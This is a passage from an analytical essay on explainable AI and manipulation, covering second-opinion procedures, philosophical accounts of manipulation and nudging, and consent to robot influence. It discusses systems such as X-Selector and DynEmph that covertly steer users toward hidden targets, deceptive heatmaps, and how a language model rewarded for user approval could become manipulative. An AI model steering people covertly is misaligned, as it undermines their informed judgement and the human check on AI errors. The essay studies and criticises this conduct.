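accuracy = *h*·*m* + *h*²·(1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*)·*m*·*h*

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right, and where only the AI is right. In the last two cases, the second person must also be right. With *h* = 0.75 and *m* = 0.80, accuracy is 86%, higher than a person or the AI achieves alone. For the fake hotel reviews, where people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, accuracy is only 69%. All three comparisons in which explained advice did better came from those reviews.

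The main drawback is that the procedure needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. This also makes the comparison somewhat unfair, since the people who received advice had no colleague to consult, and a second opinion might have helped them too. In a real workplace, the second person would also know that the case was disputed, which could change how they judged it, and the simulation doesn't capture that effect.

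### Do these remedies steer people too?

Several of these remedies arguably steer people too, but in a direction the designer approves of. The objection is strongest against explanations that adapt to trust, which give a doctor who doubts the AI arguments in its favour and a doctor who trusts it arguments against. Neither doctor gets both sides, and what they read depends partly on how they are likely to react, not only on the patient. X-Selector and DynEmph, the stock-trading systems, also chose explanations by their expected effect.

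Those systems were designed to steer people toward a particular decision, while Srinivasan and Thomason aimed to correct a general tendency to accept or reject too much advice. This aim protects people only as long as the designer keeps to it. A company could drop the counter-arguments and keep the extra persuasion for people who doubt its product. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against using estimates of trust to manipulate people, and they encourage designers to tell people that the system is modelling their trust. They didn't test whether the method still works when people know this.

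Forcing designs give people no argument for either answer, but some mislead people in other ways. Buçinca and colleagues tested a 30-second wait during which people were told that the AI was processing the image, although the AI was simulated. Srinivasan and Thomason found that falsely telling people the AI was thinking didn't reduce errors, while an openly imposed pause did.

A designer could avoid choosing a side by showing everyone the evidence for and against several options without recommending any. Fok and Weld describe this as a way to keep people active in the decision. It takes more effort to use, and someone still has to choose which evidence to show. Independent judgement avoids steering anyone because nobody sees the AI's advice, but the first person loses the final say whenever the AI disagrees.

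## When does influence through an explanation become manipulation?

On most accounts, a designer manipulates people by choosing an explanation for its effect on them and letting them believe it is the AI's real reason. Philosophers disagree about whether it is also manipulation when an explanation is true but one-sided, or when a system misleads people without anyone having planned it.

### Persuasion, coercion, deception and manipulation

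Suppose a company wants a doctor to accept its software's finding that a patient has a pneumothorax. It could use rational persuasion, giving the doctor reasons to weigh, such as a visible lung edge. It could use coercion, leaving the doctor no acceptable alternative, for instance by getting the hospital to dismiss anyone who overrides the software. Or it could use deception, causing the doctor to hold a false belief, for instance that a radiologist has already confirmed the finding.

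Manipulation is harder to identify. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) notes that philosophers usually contrast it with both coercion and rational persuasion. It overlaps with deception, since lying is one way to manipulate someone. But a true story might also steer a doctor. Before each X-ray, the screen might show one about a patient who died because a doctor missed a pneumothorax. The story contains no information about the new patient, and the doctor is free to disagree with the software, but the story would probably make the doctor more willing to accept the software's finding.

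Some philosophers also count pressure that falls short of coercion as manipulation. Noggle cites an example from medical ethics in which a doctor makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient could still refuse, but finds it awkward. Robots may be able to exert pressure too. The trading robot DynEmph, for example, came close to nagging when it stressed the same point day after day.

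The legal scholar Sunstein (2016), in *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, recommends asking separately what manipulation is, what is wrong with it, and when it might be justified. Few philosophers think it is always wrong. An interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing a bomb's location has probably done the right thing. So calling an explanation manipulative doesn't settle whether using it is permissible or legal.

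Four cases help show where the accounts differ. In each, a robot or a screen gives a doctor an AI's finding about an X-ray.

1. **Honest mistake.** The robot points at the region the model used, but the model is wrong.
2. **Convincing region.** The robot points at a region that a program chose because doctors find it convincing.
3. **One-sided truth.** The robot stresses only the true reasons that favour the finding.
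4. **Meaningless heatmap.** A designer adds a heatmap that has nothing to do with the model, because doctors accept more findings when they see it.

### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people "aren't consciously aware of" and couldn't easily become aware of (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Manipulators often exploit weaknesses in how people decide. For example, patients seem more willing to have an operation with a 90% survival rate than one with a 10% fatality rate, although the odds are the same. But Klenk (2023) points out in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation* that this account requires only that the influence is hidden, not that it exploits a weakness.

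An influence can be hidden even when everyone can see the message. Smokers can guess why a cigarette packet carries a frightening picture. But Susser and colleagues imagine that the alcohol industry had secretly paid officials to introduce the pictures, hoping that smokers would switch to drinking. The smokers' assumption would then be reasonable but false, and the influence would be hidden. Explanation cues can work the same way, as when a doctor sees a heatmap and wrongly assumes that it shows the model's evidence.

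The main counterexamples are cases of open manipulation. Klenk borrows two from other philosophers in *(Online) Manipulation*. In one, a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear", knowing that she will feel guilty, and she cancels the trip. In the other, a worker openly tempts a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to start drinking again so that she will miss a promotion.

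Susser and colleagues deny that open temptation or guilt-tripping is manipulation. They call it coercion if the target can't resist. If the target can resist but doesn't, they say the target has only acted on a bad reason. This seems too quick, because a daughter whose father guilt-trips her can know exactly what he is doing and still give in, and saying that she acted on a bad reason leaves out his part in it. However, Klenk accepts that hiddenness is useful to the theory. Anyone who gives it up needs another way to tell manipulation from coercion.

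### Too little reflection

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) counts an influence as manipulative to the extent that it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Manipulation is therefore a matter of degree. Without the word "sufficiently", the definition would cover a friend who describes an option in a cheerful voice.

Suppose officials warn people that their risk of dying from heart disease will triple unless they change a habit. If the risk goes from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, the warning is true, but "triple" sounds far more alarming than two extra deaths per 100,000 people. Sunstein thinks the warning is mildly manipulative, though perhaps justified if it saves lives. He is less inclined to object to a campaign about how much money people lose by wasting energy, because they can still work out the overall effect.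 He also suggests that a practical sign of manipulation is people justifiably feeling betrayed once they find out what happened.

How much reflection is enough is partly a value judgement, so two people could agree on every effect a heatmap has on a doctor and still disagree about whether the doctor has reflected enough.

A harder problem comes from the philosopher Moti Gorin, whose example appears in an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. James will inherit a fortune if Jacques dies, and he knows Jacques believes life would be meaningless without God. James gives him rational arguments that God doesn't exist, hoping Jacques will kill himself. Jacques thinks the arguments through, accepts them and does so. James depended on Jacques's ability to reason, so if this is manipulation, getting someone to reflect doesn't rule manipulation out.

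A defender of Sunstein could say that James did something terrible but didn't manipulate Jacques. The defender could also say that Jacques never got to reflect on why James was arguing with him. But that makes James's hidden motive the problem, which brings back the account that Sunstein was trying to improve on.

In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), Sunstein calls manipulation "a form of trickery" that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective choice. His example is telling people how sad he will be if they don't like his book. This is clearly manipulation, but it is odd to call it trickery, since anyone can see what he is doing.

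### Trickery

On Noggle's trickery account (1996), a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters less to the choice. The standard for attention makes the account useful for heatmaps and gestures, which work largely by directing attention.

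*Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) calls Noggle's account "influencer-centered" because it depends on what the influencer is trying to do. Noggle's 1996 version also judges the influence by the influencer's own standards, while some other philosophers apply objective ones. If a salesman uses a bad argument that he sincerely believes, he manipulates the customer only by objective standards.

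Nagging and emotional blackmail are a problem for this account. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing and needn't cause any false belief. In 2025, Noggle replied that pressure also works by inducing a mistake, because people give in against their own better judgement. This explains the case of a parent who buys the phone while still thinking it's a bad idea, but not that of a parent who decides, perhaps correctly, that buying it is worthwhile for some peace and quiet. In an encyclopedia entry, Noggle leaves open whether the reply will convince other philosophers.

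### Indifference to reasons

For Klenk, manipulators choose a way of influencing someone without caring whether it reveals reasons to that person. They don't have to hide anything or want anyone to believe something false. Klenk first called this carelessness, then changed the term to "indifference" because, as *Rethinking Manipulation* explains, people had taken "careless" to mean lazy, while many manipulators plan thoroughly. Klenk's example is someone who shares fake news to show which group they belong to. They may not want to deceive anyone, but whether the story is true plays no part in their choice to share it.

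This account can explain why the father and James are manipulators. The father repeats his remark because guilt works. James picks his arguments because they will lead to Jacques's death, and he would presumably have used bad arguments if they had worked better.

But many harmless things also fit the description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses people who dress up for a job interview, although one day's clothes are little evidence of what they are usually like. Noggle uses the example to argue that not all non-rational influence is manipulation, but it is also a problem for Klenk's account. One reply is that the suit does reveal a reason, because it shows that the applicant takes the job seriously. Another is that dressing up is manipulation but isn't wrong. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen argued in 2025 that manipulation often smooths social life and isn't typically bad. If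 so, calling a heatmap manipulative would not be much of a criticism.

### Where the verdicts agree and split

None of these philosophers was writing about the four X-ray cases, so the verdicts below are inferences from their definitions.

| Is it manipulation? | Hidden influence | Too little reflection | Trickery | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | No | No | No | No |
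| Convincing region | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| One-sided truth | If doctors expect both sides | If it crowds out the other reasons | If the designer thinks the other reasons matter | If someone chose the reasons for their effect |
| Meaningless heatmap | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In an **honest mistake**, the doctor may come away with a false belief, but nobody was trying to cause one. The robot shows the real basis of the finding, and the doctor can examine it. This case could still harm the patient more than any of the others. In Kayser and colleagues' experiment, an accurate explanation could support a wrong diagnosis without any manipulation. It would be less clear that the mistake was honest if the designer knew the model was barely better than guessing and had the robot point confidently anyway.

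**Convincing region.** A doctor who sees the robot point at a region will falsely assume that the region is the model's evidence, so this counts as manipulation under both the hidden-influence and the trickery accounts. Sunstein's account is less clear, because the region might contain a real sign of disease and the doctor might think about it carefully. But the doctor would probably feel betrayed on learning how the program chose the region. Most of Yang and colleagues' participants objected when they learned that the researchers had adjusted explanations about reoffending to match the participants' own way of deciding.

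A notice on the robot could explain that it points at whichever region is most likely to convince the doctor. If doctors read and understood the notice, the influence would no longer be hidden and they would have no false belief about the gesture. On Klenk's account, it would still be manipulation, because the program would choose the region in the same way.

**One-sided truth.** The accounts differ most here. Under the hidden-influence account, people's expectations matter. People expect a car advertisement to leave out the car's faults, but a doctor would expect diagnostic software to mention evidence against its finding. Sunstein generally doesn't regard giving people facts as manipulation, but in a footnote he makes an exception for disclosures that fix attention on one aspect of many. His example is compulsory labels on genetically modified food. Critics say these labels alarm people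 for no objective reason.

On Noggle's account, the designer manipulates the doctor if they are trying to distort the doctor's attention. A designer who sincerely thinks the omitted evidence is trivial is not manipulating, because they are trying to direct attention to the right place. On Klenk's account, it depends on why the designer chose those reasons. A program that stresses two reasons because it predicts they will persuade would be manipulating, while a teacher who stresses the same two because they are the strongest would not.

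Identical words can be manipulation in one case and not in the other, even though the listener's experience is the same. If we looked only at the words, we would have to say that James didn't manipulate Jacques. DynEmph is a real example of such a program, although it left people more to reflect on because it also read out the arguments it didn't stress.

Grad-CAM is one-sided too, because it zeroes out any evidence against a finding. Its inventors could have designed it this way without trying to persuade anyone, so on Klenk's account the method isn't manipulative in itself. But a company that chose Grad-CAM because it knew doctors misread the maps would be manipulating them.

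**Meaningless heatmap.** Showing doctors a heatmap that the designer knows is meaningless is manipulation on all four accounts. It is also deception, because doctors will believe that the patch marks the model's evidence. The accounts may disagree if the designer uses, in good faith, one of the heatmap methods that failed Adebayo and colleagues' tests. Noggle would then find no attempt to mislead, and Susser and colleagues would find no intention to hide anything. Klenk could still call it manipulation if the designer had looked only at how many findings doctors accepted and never asked whether the maps showed anything.

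### Can a system manipulate people if it has no intentions?

Software could test different explanation screens and keep whichever gets the most findings accepted. It might end up with the meaningless heatmap without anyone choosing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar algorithm, which tests versions of a website to increase purchases or votes for a candidate.

Sunstein thinks that manipulation requires intention, as do Susser and colleagues. Sunstein points out that snow can affect people's choices without making them reflect, and it would be odd to say that snow manipulates them. The software differs from snow because someone built it to change people's choices.

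One answer is to hold the designer responsible under a weaker standard of intention. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only aim to get someone to do something and be reckless about how. A designer who tells software to maximise acceptance and never checks how it does so would fit that description. Kate Manne goes further. In her example, Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her, and the presents make them feel guilty. Manne thinks Joan manipulates them even though she doesn't consciously intend to.

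Other philosophers accept that software can manipulate, but only in a looser sense, or call its influence "manipulation-like". In a Cardiff University blog post, *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, Klenk proposes focusing on influence that isn't accidental. That would exclude the weather but could include recommender systems and generative AI.

Carroll and colleagues offer a more practical approach in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023). They identify four dimensions of manipulation by AI:

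- **Incentives.** Would influencing people help the system to achieve its objective? A recommender system, for instance, might do better if its users became more predictable. Researchers can study this with a causal influence diagram, which uses arrows to show how a system's actions lead to its reward. If a path runs from the explanation through the doctor's belief to the reward, the system has an incentive to change that belief.
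- **Intent.** *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) quotes their definition, under which a system has intent if it "can be understood as engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how its behaviour affects an objective. It doesn't have to reason as a human does. The purpose is to separate a systematic pattern from chance.
- **Covertness.** Are people unaware of how the system is influencing them?
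- **Harm.** Does the influence leave people worse off?

The table applies these dimensions to three systems.

| | Incentive | Intent | Covertness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM heatmap on a wrong finding | None, since the calculation ignores the viewer | No | Low, if doctors know what it shows | Possible |
| Software that keeps whichever screen raises acceptance | Yes | Unclear, since it may work by trial and error | High, unless someone tells the doctors | Depends on how often the AI is right |
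| DynEmph | Yes | Yes, since it predicts people's responses and picks the best option | High, since participants never saw the target | No clear loss of money |

The dimensions describe a system well, but they don't settle how much of each makes it manipulative. Manipulation probably doesn't require harm. In Sunstein's example, a seller manipulates someone into buying a car that they end up enjoying. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

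Incentives can also change as a system becomes more persuasive. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system with little power over people may have no incentive to try to change them, even if it directly optimises their feedback. A system that can influence people easily will often have that incentive. A language model rewarded whenever users approve of its explanations could therefore become manipulative as its writing improves, even if its designers keep the same objective.

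Recent work on AI still relies heavily on covertness to define manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface that warns people about manipulative tactics, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective that is hidden from them. Under this definition, DynEmph would be manipulative even though its hidden objective was to make the participant money, while a chatbot that openly guilt-trips people might not be. The researchers measure the effect of manipulation by how far people's beliefs shift during a conversation. This is practical, but honest persuasion also shifts beliefs, so the measure can't identify manipulation by itself.

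### Can transparency itself be manipulation?

Hao Wang argues in *Transparency as Manipulation?* (2022) that publishing how an algorithm works, often recommended as a remedy for hidden influence, can itself manipulate people. Wang's main example is the FICO credit score, which more than 90% of US lenders use. Anyone can find out what kinds of data go into it.

Klenk reconstructs Wang's argument as follows. Borrowers learn that the score rewards paying bills on time, so they try to do so. Gradually, they come to see the score's standards as natural and objective, and stop asking whether the system is arbitrary or unfair. Lenders benefit because they can charge these well-behaved borrowers high interest with less risk of default. Lenders are also far more powerful than borrowers. Wang concludes that lenders are exploiting a vulnerability for their own ends, and that this is manipulation.

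Klenk thinks Wang's conclusion may be right but the argument for it fails. Wang takes the idea of exploiting vulnerabilities from Susser and colleagues, who treat it as a means of manipulation, not as what defines it. Klenk compares this to police work, which sometimes involves violence but isn't recognised by it. For Susser and colleagues, manipulation requires hidden influence, but the facts about the credit score are public.

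Klenk also doubts that accepting norms as objective is a vulnerability, since people do it all the time and it is often useful. If it were one, helpfulness towards others would seem to be one too. And if the problem is that people stop thinking critically, they lose something whether or not a powerful company benefits, so the imbalance of power can't be what makes accepting norms as objective a vulnerability.

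In a 2022 response to Wang, Ulrik Franke questioned how much the label matters. Franke argues that even if transparency manipulates people, that alone doesn't make it good or bad, and different people can reasonably take different attitudes to it. Franke contrasts Socrates, who thought the unexamined life not worth living, with Alfred North Whitehead, who valued being able to do more things without thinking about them. A borrower who pays bills on time out of habit has lost a chance to reflect, but may have better uses for the time.

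Wang replied in *Why Should We Care About the Manipulative Power of Algorithmic Transparency?* (2023), agreeing with some of Franke's points but maintaining that society has a moral duty to care about this kind of manipulation. Wang also says that manipulation doesn't have to work through the slow disciplining of behaviour that the philosopher Michel Foucault described. For example, companies can change people's options directly. Klenk accepts that they can, but doesn't see what transparency would contribute in those cases.

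Klenk's own solution is to ask why a company is being transparent. On this view, a lender would be manipulating borrowers if it published its criteria because borrowers who know them are more profitable, without caring whether they learn anything that gives them a reason to comply. Publishing the same criteria so that borrowers can understand and challenge its decisions would not be manipulation.

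This is a better argument than Wang's, but it depends on motives, which outsiders usually can't see. Motives are easier to judge when software chooses the explanation. X-Selector's published rule, for example, shows whether revealing reasons played a part in the choice. With an ordinary heatmap, an investigator would need other evidence, such as whether the company tested the map for faithfulness or only for its effect on sales.

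### Dark patterns and pitfalls

Designers use the term "dark pattern" for an interface that works against its users, such as a subscription that takes one click to start and many to cancel. Chromik and colleagues applied the idea to explanations in 2019. A company might hide an explanation behind several menus, or make people do something it wants before they can see one. Companies have a reason to do this when a useful explanation would reveal something about their business or put customers off.

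Some of these patterns don't count as manipulation on every account. An explanation that is very hard to find pressures people to give up looking, but it doesn't trick them, and they may be well aware of the obstacle. A placebic explanation can trick people, which makes it more like the meaningless heatmap.

Ehsan and Riedl introduced the term "explainability pitfall" in 2021 for unintended harmful effects of explanations. In their case study, people with and without a background in AI put unwarranted trust in numerical explanations of an AI's behaviour. They couldn't tell from the numbers why the AI had acted as it did, but still took them as a sign of intelligence.

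A rule against deliberate deception won't prevent pitfalls, because the designer isn't deceiving anyone on purpose. Finding pitfalls requires tests in which some of the AI's advice is wrong.

A pitfall can also become a dark pattern without any change to the screen. Suppose a company adds a heatmap because it expects doctors to catch more errors. A trial then shows that doctors accept more of the AI's wrong findings with the map and no more of its correct ones. If the company keeps the map because sales are up, it can no longer call the effect unintended. A company that suspects the problem and avoids running the trial is harder to classify. It has no proof that the map misleads anyone, but its conduct fits what Baron describes as recklessness and Klenk as indifference.

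## Is it acceptable to steer people towards a better decision without telling them?

Steering people without telling them each time can be acceptable if they agreed to the method beforehand and can still check the evidence. The case for steering people who know nothing about it is much weaker, because steering that would work just as well in the open doesn't need to be hidden, and steering that works only when hidden probably depends on people misunderstanding what they see.

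### The case for well-meant steering

*Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003) defends libertarian paternalism, in which a planner tries to influence people's choices in a way that makes them better off but leaves them free to choose something else. The usual tool is a nudge, a change in how options are presented that predictably shifts choices without removing any option. For example, some employers enrol workers in a pension plan unless they opt out, and far more workers join than when they have to sign up themselves.

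Sunstein and Thaler's main example is a cafeteria where customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. The director could arrange the food to make customers better off, at random, or to make them as obese as possible. She could also try to give them what they would choose on their own, but it may be unclear what that is, because their choices depend on the order. Since she has to put something first, Sunstein and Thaler think she may as well choose an order that helps her customers.

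They also reject the assumption that people nearly always choose what is best for them. People choose ice cream well because they have tried the flavours, but they have much less experience choosing medical treatments or investments.

Both points seem to apply to AI advice. Software has to present its reasons in some order and wording, and showing every reason can overwhelm people. People also misjudge when to trust an AI. Berger and colleagues found that people often keep a wrong answer when the AI's advice is correct.

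Fukuchi and Yamada based their stock-trading systems on libertarian paternalism, which means guiding people without forcing them. They hoped this would preserve users' autonomy, let them avoid the AI's mistakes, and keep the AI from making decisions they hadn't fully agreed to.

The cafeteria comparison fails in one respect, because an explanation makes a claim and putting fruit at the front of a line does not. A designer can check whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its output, or put the strongest evidence first, without predicting how anyone will react. Designers have to present an explanation in some way, but they don't have to choose the presentation for its effect on a particular person.

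Libertarian critics in the online magazine Cato Unbound similarly complain that calling paternalism inevitable exploits people's tendency to accept a description of a situation as given. They also fear a slippery slope, as when smoking bans spread from planes to bars and restaurants. Sunstein and Thaler reply that the slope can't be steep while people can easily opt out.

### Are people free to refuse?

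Being able to opt out protects people less when the nudge is an explanation than when it is enrolment in a pension plan. A worker who leaves the plan has escaped the nudge completely. A doctor who rejects the AI's finding has still seen the reasons the software picked to persuade them, and won't ask for the missing ones without knowing they exist.

Secrecy doesn't always take away the freedom to refuse, though. De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, argue that people can find a nudge easy to resist even when they couldn't easily notice it. A doctor who clearly sees a healthy lung can reject the software's finding without knowing how it selected its reasons, but doctors who can do this are the ones who least need steering.

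Varied decisions can't show that a robot respected people's freedom of choice, although Fukuchi and Yamada infer this from the decisions of their 51 traders. At most, variety shows that the robot didn't completely control everyone. Suppose 60 of 100 people buy shares when a robot stresses the reasons to buy, but only 40 of the same 100 would have bought if it had stressed the reasons to sell. The group splits 60 to 40 either way, yet the emphasis changed what at least 20 of them did. People can also choose freely and all do the same thing, as when everyone leaves a burning building by the nearest exit.

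Fukuchi and Yamada also point out that people's decisions moved closer to the hidden target over time, especially among those who had at first gone against it. They interpret this as people spontaneously coming to rely more on the system, but successful steering would produce the same pattern. If moving away from the target and moving towards it both count as signs of freedom, very few results could have counted as evidence against freedom.

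A better test would randomly vary which reasons the robot stresses for the same price chart and count how many decisions change. Some of those changes might be reasonable responses to good arguments, so the researchers should explain to people how the robot chose its emphasis and ask whether they stand by their decisions. The researchers should also, as Fukuchi and Yamada accept, have the robot steer people towards a bad decision to see who avoids it.

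Fukuchi and Yamada also suggest stronger nudges for people who react too slowly when a decision is urgent. That might improve results, but the freedom to hesitate is worth less if the system responds to hesitation by pushing harder.

### When the designer or the AI is wrong

To steer people towards a better decision, a designer has to know which decision is better. Sunstein and Thaler accept that planners often can't measure this directly and suggest three substitutes. A planner could follow what most people would choose if asked, require everyone to make an explicit choice, or pick the arrangement that the fewest people opt out of.

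Counting opt-outs would be a poor guide for AI explanations. If only 10% of drivers opt out of organ donation, most of the others may be content with it, but a similarly low override rate among doctors may only mean that the AI's explanation is persuasive. Requiring an explicit choice is more promising, and resembles asking doctors for their own diagnosis before they see the AI's.

If the system knows the better decision, why have a person decide at all? One answer is that a person has to take responsibility. Another is that a target can be better on average and still be wrong in cases a person would catch. But a designer with a target as accurate as Li and Yin's could also just show it to people.

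Steering can work just as well when the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI gives 100 recommendations, 80 of them correct, and a persuasive explanation leads half the doctors who would have rejected each one to accept it. The table compares doctors who are poor at spotting the AI's mistakes with doctors who are good at it.

| | Poor at spotting mistakes (*a* = 0.75, *b* = 0.50) | Good at spotting mistakes (*a* = 0.90, *b* = 0.30) |
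|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations rejected without steering | 20 | 8 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected without steering | 10 | 14 |
| Right decisions without steering | 70 | 86 |
| Right decisions with steering | 70 + 10 − 5 = 75 | 86 + 4 − 7 = 83 |

If the explanation is equally persuasive for right and wrong advice, steering helps only when most of the advice that people reject is correct:

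*p*(1 − *a*) > (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)

The doctors who are poor at spotting mistakes benefit if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. The others benefit only if it is right more than 87.5% of the time. A designer therefore needs to know both how often the AI is right and how good its users are at spotting mistakes.

Sunstein and Thaler reply to worries about mistaken planners that choosers make mistakes too, and that the right to opt out protects people from bad plans. But an explanation that makes people less likely to reject wrong advice weakens that protection. Fukuchi and Yamada suggest that differences between users could help a group avoid the AI's failures, as a form of "collective intelligence". This could work if several radiologists vote on each scan, but it wouldn't help a patient whose only doctor has followed the AI's wrong advice.

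Hospitals often keep a doctor in the process to provide an independent check. When steered, the doctors who are good at spotting mistakes let through 13 wrong recommendations instead of 6. The hospital may think two independent opinions support each of those recommendations, when the AI's opinion helped to produce the doctor's.

The check may also weaken over time. A review of robots that adapt to individual users, *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026), warns that people who get too much help may start to defer to the robot and lose confidence and skill. It adds that a company may not notice, because the same behaviour raises the compliance and efficiency it measures. The warning fits the power-plant experiment, in which people working alone understood the plant better than most groups with an expert agent.

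Defenders can rightly reply that steering can also make people more careful, as when Srinivasan and Thomason's system gave counter-arguments to people with very high trust. But if doctors come to doubt a finding only when the software prompts them, they will miss any mistakes it doesn't flag.

The designer may also gain from the decision. Sunstein and Thaler expect competition to restrain a cafeteria, because customers won't come back for healthy food that tastes terrible. But this works because diners can taste the food. People who don't know that a company is steering them can't switch to a competitor for that reason. Andriella and colleagues accept that a robot may influence people if it does so openly, helps them towards goals they already have, and lets them refuse with an understanding of what it is doing. Secret steering fails the first condition even if the designer means well.

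### Do nudges still work when people know about them?

Most experiments suggest that designers don't have to choose between being open about a nudge and making it effective, at least for defaults, which are options that take effect unless someone changes them. The philosopher Luc Bovens had suggested otherwise in 2009, when he said that nudges "work best in the dark".

In *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?*, Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018) used a default to encourage people to contribute to climate protection. The default raised contributions, and telling people about its possible influence, its purpose or both made no significant difference.

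A meta-analysis of 23 publications, *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025), points the same way. It found that nudges changed behaviour slightly more when people knew about them, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.23). This difference disappeared when the researchers used only experiments that included a group without a nudge, and corrections for publication bias gave estimates from −0.09 to 0.40. The results give little reason to think that disclosure stops a default from working, but they don't show that it helps.

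In some experiments, though, disclosing the attempt to steer people made it less effective. *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) describes an experiment with a default that encouraged people to give part of a 50-cent bonus to charity. When people knew about the default, the share who gave fell from 62% to 50%. In another experiment, a message about what other people chose was less effective at steering people towards a risky lottery when the researchers disclosed its purpose.

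Michaelsen also gives reasons to doubt the general finding:

- **Many people don't take in the disclosure.** In several experiments, only about half the participants or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about it. In two others, about a third noticed that the researchers had preselected an option, and even with a disclosure pointing this out, the share rose only to almost 60%.
- **People may be trying to please the researchers.** The nudge often encourages them to do the researchers a favour, such as answering extra questions without pay. Many participants are online workers who need the researchers' approval to get paid, so a disclosure can read like an instruction.
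- **The disclosure can act as a second nudge.** One message had a larger effect on its own than the default did.

*Nudging* (2023), an experiment with 623 people, also found that disclosure made people more likely to keep a default, but only if they were slow to decide.

Even a reliable finding about defaults might not apply to explanations. Of the 117 effects in the meta-analysis, 103 came from defaults. A default can work because changing it takes effort or because people see it as a recommendation, and both reasons still hold when people are told about the default. An explanation, however, works largely because people believe it. If doctors saw the notice "we chose this region because doctors find it convincing" under a heatmap, many would probably stop treating the region as evidence.

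Even if a nudge still works after disclosure, people may not approve of it. They may have ignored the notice or found the nudge hard to resist.

Telling people afterwards that they were nudged can make them think less of whoever nudged them. Michaelsen reports that this happened in some experiments, which is consistent with the objections of Yang and colleagues' participants.

### Announcing a policy or each instance

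Bovens distinguishes between being open about a type of nudge and being open about each use of it. A hospital could tell its staff once that its software picks explanations for their expected effect on decisions, or it could put a notice on every screen where the software does this.

The right form of disclosure depends on its purpose. Announcing the policy lets staff, patients and regulators debate and object to it. But a doctor who read the announcement in January may not think of it while looking at an X-ray in June. Michaelsen proposes that protecting people's judgement in that moment requires them to know a nudge is present and what it is meant to make them do. Nearly all the experiments test messages that people see when they make a choice, so they provide little evidence about whether a general announcement would change behaviour.

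Some ethicists take a middle position, requiring only that an attentive and knowledgeable person could spot each nudge. DynEmph partly meets this standard, because anyone can hear the robot raise its voice and see it swing its arm, although they can't see which decision it is steering them towards. X-Selector does worse because it hides some explanations completely, so even a very attentive person can't notice them. A button that reveals everything the software left out would largely solve this problem without a warning on every screen.

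### Training people instead

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017), in *Nudging and Boosting*, contrast nudges with "boosts", which build people's own ability to make decisions. For example, someone can learn to ask how large a risk was to begin with whenever a headline says it has doubled. Nudging and boosting differ partly in their assumptions about human ability. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff say nudging starts from the idea that poor decision-making is widespread and hard to change. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Boosting decision-making skills*, boosting assumes that people can decide much better than many expect.

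Suppose an AI often mistakes folds of skin for collapsed lungs. A nudge might highlight the evidence against a finding whenever the system predicts that the doctor is about to wrongly accept it. A boost would teach doctors to tell a skin fold from a lung edge themselves.

The boost has several advantages. Doctors know they are receiving it, they can use it when the system's target is wrong, and they keep the skill if the hospital changes its software. The boost is also harder to misuse than Li and Yin's method, which someone could make harmful just by changing its targets. Hertwig's *Boosting good decisions* also presents competence as a counterweight to commercial nudging.

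However, training takes time, and it can't help with errors that have no pattern a person could learn. A boost can also be biased, because a company could design a course that mainly teaches doctors to trust its product. A company that earns more when people accept its advice has little reason to pay for training that helps them reject it.

Müller's review and an experiment by Shymanski and colleagues give some support for training. In the experiment, people did better on later tests after practising with heatmaps or useful explanations. But the experiments on X-Selector and DynEmph didn't include a group that received training instead, so they can't show which approach would have helped more.

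A designer can use both nudges and boosts. Hertwig, Michie and colleagues (2025), in *Moving from nudging to boosting*, call for a shift towards boosts, but Hertwig also says the two can complement each other. A hospital could train its doctors and also use an openly announced prompt for rare, dangerous errors.

### Can people consent to a robot's influence?

If people agreed beforehand to let a system steer them, it might not need to announce every attempt. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, doubt that giving people information is enough to secure their informed consent to a social robot. Consent in medicine requires understanding, which a patient lacks if they agree to a "tissue removal" without realising that the surgeon will take out a whole organ.

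One of the two obstacles Berzuk and colleagues see is a mismatch between how a robot appears and what it does. DynEmph's raised voice and glowing eyes suggest that the robot is convinced, but they reflect a prediction about the listener. Berzuk and colleagues argue that people react to lifelike behaviour partly by instinct, so they may respond as if the robot were convinced even after being told how it works.

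The other obstacle is that the robot can influence people's decision to consent. They may trust it both as a computer that seems objective and as a companion they don't want to disappoint. Berzuk and colleagues doubt that consent produced by the robot's influence means much.

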